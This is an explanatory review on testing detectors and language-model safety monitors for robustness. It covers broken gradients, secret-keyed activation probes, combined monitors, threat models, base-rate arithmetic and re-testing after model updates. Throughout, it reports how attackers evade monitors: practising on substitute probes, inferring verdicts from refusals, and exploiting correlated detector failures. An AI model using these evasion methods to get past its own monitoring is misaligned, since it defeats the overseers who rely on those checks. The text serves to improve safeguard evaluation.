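Some defences resist attack because their gradients are useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three causes. A step such as rounding can leave no gradient at all, random choices can make each gradient unreliable, and a very long chain of computation can make gradients extremely small or large. They found at least one of these causes in seven of the nine defences they examined, and their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

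Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the resulting security false because the adversarial examples still exist. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The encoding kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 50% against its designers' attack. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient, accuracy fell to 0% with the same perturbation budget.

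Broken gradients can also harm the defender. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had kept 47%. The network with the encoding was trained against the designers' own weaker attack, so it did not learn to resist the images that a better search finds.

Designers often relied on attacks needing too much computation to be practical. One group, whose defence randomly resized and padded each image, dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner approximated that attack by sampling, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. They argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. That is reasonable when attackers can search on their own computers. The extra work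 matters more if every attempt must go through the defender's server, where the defender can count attempts and stop them.

### Keeping the detector secret

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle (1883), which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a secret key is public. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner apply a similar standard to defences, which should assume that an attacker at least knows the model's design and training method and can query it. The weights and the outcomes of random choices can reasonably stay secret.

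Keeping the weights secret protects a monitor poorly, however, because training tends to produce similar detectors. If two developers train probes on similar examples from the same model, both will probably find much the same direction in its activations. An attacker can then train their own probe and practise evading it. In the same way, most attacks on one image detector also evaded a second, secret one.

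In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) replace the learned direction with a random direction w that depends on a secret key. They fine-tune the language model so that its activations point towards w when an answer is harmful and away from it otherwise. The signal is the cosine between the activations and w, the same measure the honeypot detector used, averaged over the answer's tokens.

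Practising on a monitor with a different key should help little, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, one for each activation, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

At a 1% false positive rate, attackers who practised on a substitute got 93% of harmful answers past an ordinary probe, but only 37% past the keyed one. The 37% figure probably makes the keyed probe look too strong, because the same kind of attack evaded it 68% of the time when attackers ignored the probe altogether. An informed attacker could do the same, though 68% is still lower than the 93% for the ordinary probe.

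Fine-tuning the model in this way lowered its scores on seven standard tests by up to 2.2 points, with the largest drop in programming. Aremu and colleagues assumed that attackers could see the model's answers but never the monitor's verdicts. That assumption fits a monitor that silently records suspicious conversations, although such a monitor lets the first harmful answer through. It doesn't fit a monitor that blocks answers, because attackers can infer each verdict from whether they receive an answer.

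Query limits slow down attackers who learn from those verdicts. Estimating the gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture one colour value at a time takes at least 3,072 queries per step. More efficient methods need fewer, but a limit of 100 queries a day would still be a serious obstacle. Limits do much less against someone who develops the attack on a substitute model and sends only the finished version.

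### Combining monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. Only 1% of attacks get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same attacks. Adding monitors can also increase false alarms. Three monitors that each flag 1% of ordinary inputs could together flag nearly 3%. To stay at 1%, a developer would then have to raise each monitor's threshold for flagging, so each would catch fewer attacks.

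He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three CIFAR-10 detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Two were networks, one taking the image as input and the other the classifier's inner layers. The third was the density detector of Feinman and colleagues. Without a detector, fooling the classifier took an average Euclidean change of 0.11 to the image. Evading all three detectors as well took 0.18, which was still invisible.

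To find out why combining the detectors helped so little, the researchers made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

| Attack aimed at | Also evaded image network | Also evaded inner-layer network | Also evaded density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | – |

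The density detector was almost redundant, since nearly every image that evaded one of the networks evaded it too. There was less overlap between the images that evaded each of the two networks, but an attacker who knows about all the detectors can search for an image that evades all of them at once.

Xu and colleagues chose squeezers to cover each other's weaknesses, but combining them did not help much either. On MNIST, every attack succeeded. An attacker needed an average change of 3.86 to fool the classifier behind the one-bit squeezer, and 4.76 to evade a detector that also used median smoothing. On CIFAR-10, beating the combination took a smaller change than beating colour reduction alone, 0.60 against 0.95, probably because the search against the single squeezer had missed images that needed less change.

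Later ensembles of classifiers were also vulnerable to attack. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three of them. One trained its members on different tasks, one rewarded varied predictions during training, and one used members with different numerical precision. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to below 5%.

The evidence from the keyed monitor is more encouraging. Aremu and colleagues tested 1,000 attempts against monitors with four different keys. If each monitor missed 37% of attempts independently of the others, about 1.9% would evade all four (0.37⁴). In fact 16 attempts (1.6%) did, and six of those also evaded a monitor with a fifth key. The failures were therefore close to independent, although 16 is a small sample. Each key had its own fine-tuned version of the model, so adding keys to a single model might not bring the same benefit.

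### A signal from outside the model

A separate classifier does not share the monitored model's activations, so an attack that changes those activations won't necessarily affect it. But this separation isn't enough against a white-box attacker. Lapid and colleagues' detectors were separate networks, and they still missed most informed attacks before they were retrained.

Separate classifiers that anyone can download are especially easy to evade, because attackers can practise on the same classifier or a similar one. In tests by Aremu and colleagues, attackers who did this evaded two public text classifiers 79% and 85% of the time. Probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which suggests that a private classifier that reads different evidence should be a better partner for a probe. Running that classifier on everything takes the most compute, while a cascade like the one for Gemini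 takes less but is easier to bypass.

Human reviewers differ from the monitored model more than another network does. An attacker can't compute a gradient through a person's judgement, and a reviewer who sees a cat in a picture labelled "dog" can spot the error without any detection signal. Harmful text is harder to judge, since a reviewer may need expert knowledge to tell a dangerous chemistry question from a legitimate one. Experiments on evasion rarely include reviewers, so it is unclear how much they help.

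Human reviewers are also too slow to read every request. If a service receives a million requests a day and its monitor flags 0.05% of them, reviewers have 500 to read, but they never see attacks that evaded the monitor. Random checks can catch some of these. If reviewers read one request in 10,000 at random, they have a 0.01% chance of seeing any single attack, but a 63% chance of seeing at least one if the same person sends 10,000 attacks. These checks also require reading ordinary users' messages, and Aremu and colleagues warn that hidden monitoring without clear disclosure can become opaque surveillance.

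## How should a claim of robust detection be tested?

Nobody can test the claim that a detector "catches 95% of attacks" until its designers say which attacks they mean. If a critic found a way past the detector, the designers could reply that the attacker knew more, or changed the image more, than they meant to allow. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, which specifies the attacker a defence should withstand, such claims are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

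### What the claim must specify

A threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image detector, the main capability is the perturbation budget, which is how much the attacker may change the image. An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claimed budget. If the designers claim robustness to Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds 1.5 but stays within a per-pixel limit is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. A language-model monitor usually has no such budget, so its designers should say how many messages the attacker can send and whether the attacker sees scores, refusals or nothing.

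Designers should also list anything they keep secret. Carlini and colleagues generally accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random noise for every input meets both conditions, but a fixed list of random numbers added to a network's output fails because an attacker who knows the normal output can find the list by subtraction.

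Anyone claiming robust detection also needs to name the harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each rule for users, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement for the safeguards, and naming the people the safeguards should stop.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues stated their weights explicitly when they set thresholds for their Gemini probes. They counted a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as much as a missed attack. A reader who disagrees with those weights can recalculate the result with different ones.

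### Five recommendations from 2017

Carlini and Wagner ended their study of ten detectors with five recommendations. They said many of these might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined followed none of them.

Carlini and Wagner's first recommendation was that designers test their detectors against strong attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues designed their one-step attack to show that networks behave almost like weighted sums, not to test defenses seriously. On MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of examples from this attack and another early one, but only 75% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

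Designers should also show that a fully informed attacker fails. Such an attacker can do anything a less informed one can, so a sound white-box test covers weaker attackers as well. Resisting attackers who are unaware of the detector doesn't show that it would resist informed ones. Carlini and Wagner included unaware attackers to show that some detectors failed even against them, and later discouraged researchers from citing the study to justify testing only against such attackers. Random testing is also insufficient, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

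The third recommendation is to report true and false positive rates instead of accuracy. Suppose half the test inputs are attacks. A detector that catches 20% of them and never raises a false alarm has the same 60% accuracy as one that catches 90% but flags 70% of ordinary inputs. The first could be useful, but the second is nearly worthless. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which also makes it possible to compare detectors.

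"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" recommends testing a detector on several datasets because results on simple images often don't carry over to others. Two of the ten detectors it tested caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't try to evade them. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of ordinary images.

Finally, designers should release their code. Carlini and colleagues report that when nine defences were re-tested for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them. Code can also reveal mistakes that a paper doesn't mention. Tramèr and colleagues read the source code for the detector that combines noise with a count of attack steps, and found the step-size flaw in its original test. But according to Carlini and colleagues in 2019, there was only one re-testing paper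 for every ten that proposed a defence, so the lack of a published break is weak evidence that a detector works.

### When an adaptive test misleads

By 2020 nearly all designers tested against adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues weakened all 13 defences they examined. One easily overlooked reason such tests miss weaknesses is that the objective the attack optimises may not match what the attacker needs. Even a perfect search could then return an input that fails as an attack, so a low success rate would be little evidence that the detector is robust.

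Yin and colleagues, for example, asymmetrically trained one detector for each class. In the version without a separate classifier, the system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, then rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but its objective left out the score of the correct class.

Suppose the original image shows a cat, the threshold is 0, and only two classes matter. The numbers are invented.

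| Image | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Designers' objective | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | −4 | −4 | Cat |
| Altered image A | 6 | 5 | 5 | Cat, so the attack fails |
| Altered image B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Dog and accepted, so the attack succeeds |

A search with this objective ranks A above B, so the evaluator records a failed attack even though a successful one was available. Ranking by the "dog" score minus the "cat" score would have put B first.

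In the version with a separate classifier, the designers' objective rewarded raising the scores of detectors that did not affect the outcome. With objectives that matched what an attacker needed to achieve, the robust accuracy of both versions fell by almost 20 percentage points, as described earlier.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected these detectors to survive because the designers seemed to have done everything right. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to check whether the objective could improve while the attack failed.

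An informed attack should do much better than an uninformed one, so a small gap between their results is also a warning sign. Another of the 13 defences blends each image with others before classifying it. The network kept 63% accuracy against an attack that ignored this defence and about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same network reached without it.

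Carlini and colleagues list further checks:

- A larger perturbation budget should never make an attack less successful.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.
- An attacker who knows the parameters should beat one who doesn't.
- With no limit on changes, every attack should eventually succeed.

The last check also applies to detectors, because an attacker who can change the picture without limit can replace it with a genuine one of another class, which a usable detector has to accept. The retrained detectors of Lapid and colleagues did poorly on the first check, since detection generally improved as the attacker's budget grew. Tramèr's reduction provides a different kind of check. If a claim of robust detection implies a classifier far more robust than any known, the attacks used to test the detector were probably weak.

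Withstanding a standard collection of attacks doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, the leading automated collection in 2020, only partly succeeded against two defences that the same researchers broke completely, and it could not be run directly on many detectors.

### What the error rates mean when attacks are rare

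Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits systems that look for break-ins to computers. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor of rare events. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, then

share of alarms that are real = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, so p is 0.0001.

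| True positive rate | False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 9,999 | 0.02% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 2 | about 100 | 2% |

At a 1% false positive rate, reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged messages to find one harmful one. If each message took five minutes, reviewing a day's flagged messages would take 840 hours. At a 0.01% rate, it would take about 16 hours.

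The bottom two rows show what happens if informed attackers cut detection to 2%. The monitor then catches two out of 100 harmful messages, whatever its false-alarm rate. At the 1% rate, the operator might not notice, because total alarms would fall only from 10,089 to 10,001, and chance alone typically changes the number of false alarms by about 100 between batches. At the 0.01% rate, alarms would fall from about 190 to 102, which is much easier to spot.

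Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test on 10,000 ordinary messages would produce one false alarm on average. Even a test with no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of 0.03%, or 300 per million messages. A claim of a 0.01% rate therefore needs a test on far more than 10,000 messages.

### Holding out whole datasets

Both error rates depend on the test data. In the usual test, developers pool several datasets and set aside some prompts from each, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with training on all but one dataset, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. The 18 datasets held about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary emails.

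A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, had an AUC of 99.6% in the usual test and 91.2% on held-out datasets. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The probe did much worse on some individual datasets. On ordinary emails from the company Enron, its false positive rate was 0.8% when it had been trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. Across the six datasets that allowed this comparison, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. The results also varied between models. Probes using Llama's activations caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while probes using a small Qwen model's activations caught none.

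One likely reason is that a probe can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those eleven, knowing the source was enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier identified the source from Llama's activations 89% of the time. But this may not be the whole explanation. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts also showed a large drop.

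David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used the same method on 13 datasets and found that an average can hide a serious failure. After each message, they added a neutral instruction to read it carefully, and they took the probe's reading at that instruction. On Llama, this barely changed the average AUC, but on one dataset the AUC fell from 83% to 63%. They also report detection at a 1% false positive rate. This matters because, in the earlier study of typing errors, about three typos per message lowered one probe's detection rate by 12 points but barely changed its AUC.

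The test data should differ from both the training data and the data used to choose the threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on traffic from one Google service and tested them on traffic from another. For ordinary traffic, they set the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding and tested it on coding prompts.

Testing a probe on held-out datasets shows how well it works on unfamiliar text, but these tests don't include attempts to evade it. Fomin therefore treats adversarial testing as a separate requirement.

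### Testing again after an update

A sound result can also stop holding when the language model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case, an update to a Mistral model raised it from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms in the example above. The AUC fell by less than 0.6 points because the update raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts.

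Another Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing detection from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUC. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed both problems.

Nine of the ten large increases came from updates that started from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, so updates between finished chat models may be less disruptive. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target without new labels. Resetting it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, so developers need to measure that again too. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for the additional reason that attackers keep finding new methods. It also advises developers to have outsiders gather or review the evidence.

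### Questions to ask about a claim

- Which attacker should the detector withstand, with what knowledge, access and budget?
- Which harm should it catch, and how many false alarms can its operator handle?
- What share of attacks does it catch at that false positive rate, on each dataset separately?
- Did the testers attack the model and the detector together, and could their objective improve while the attack failed?
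- Did better-informed attackers and larger budgets succeed more often?
- Did the developers keep whole datasets out of both training and the choice of threshold?
- Can outsiders obtain the code and the trained detector, and has anyone outside tried to break it?
- Who will measure both error rates again after the next update?
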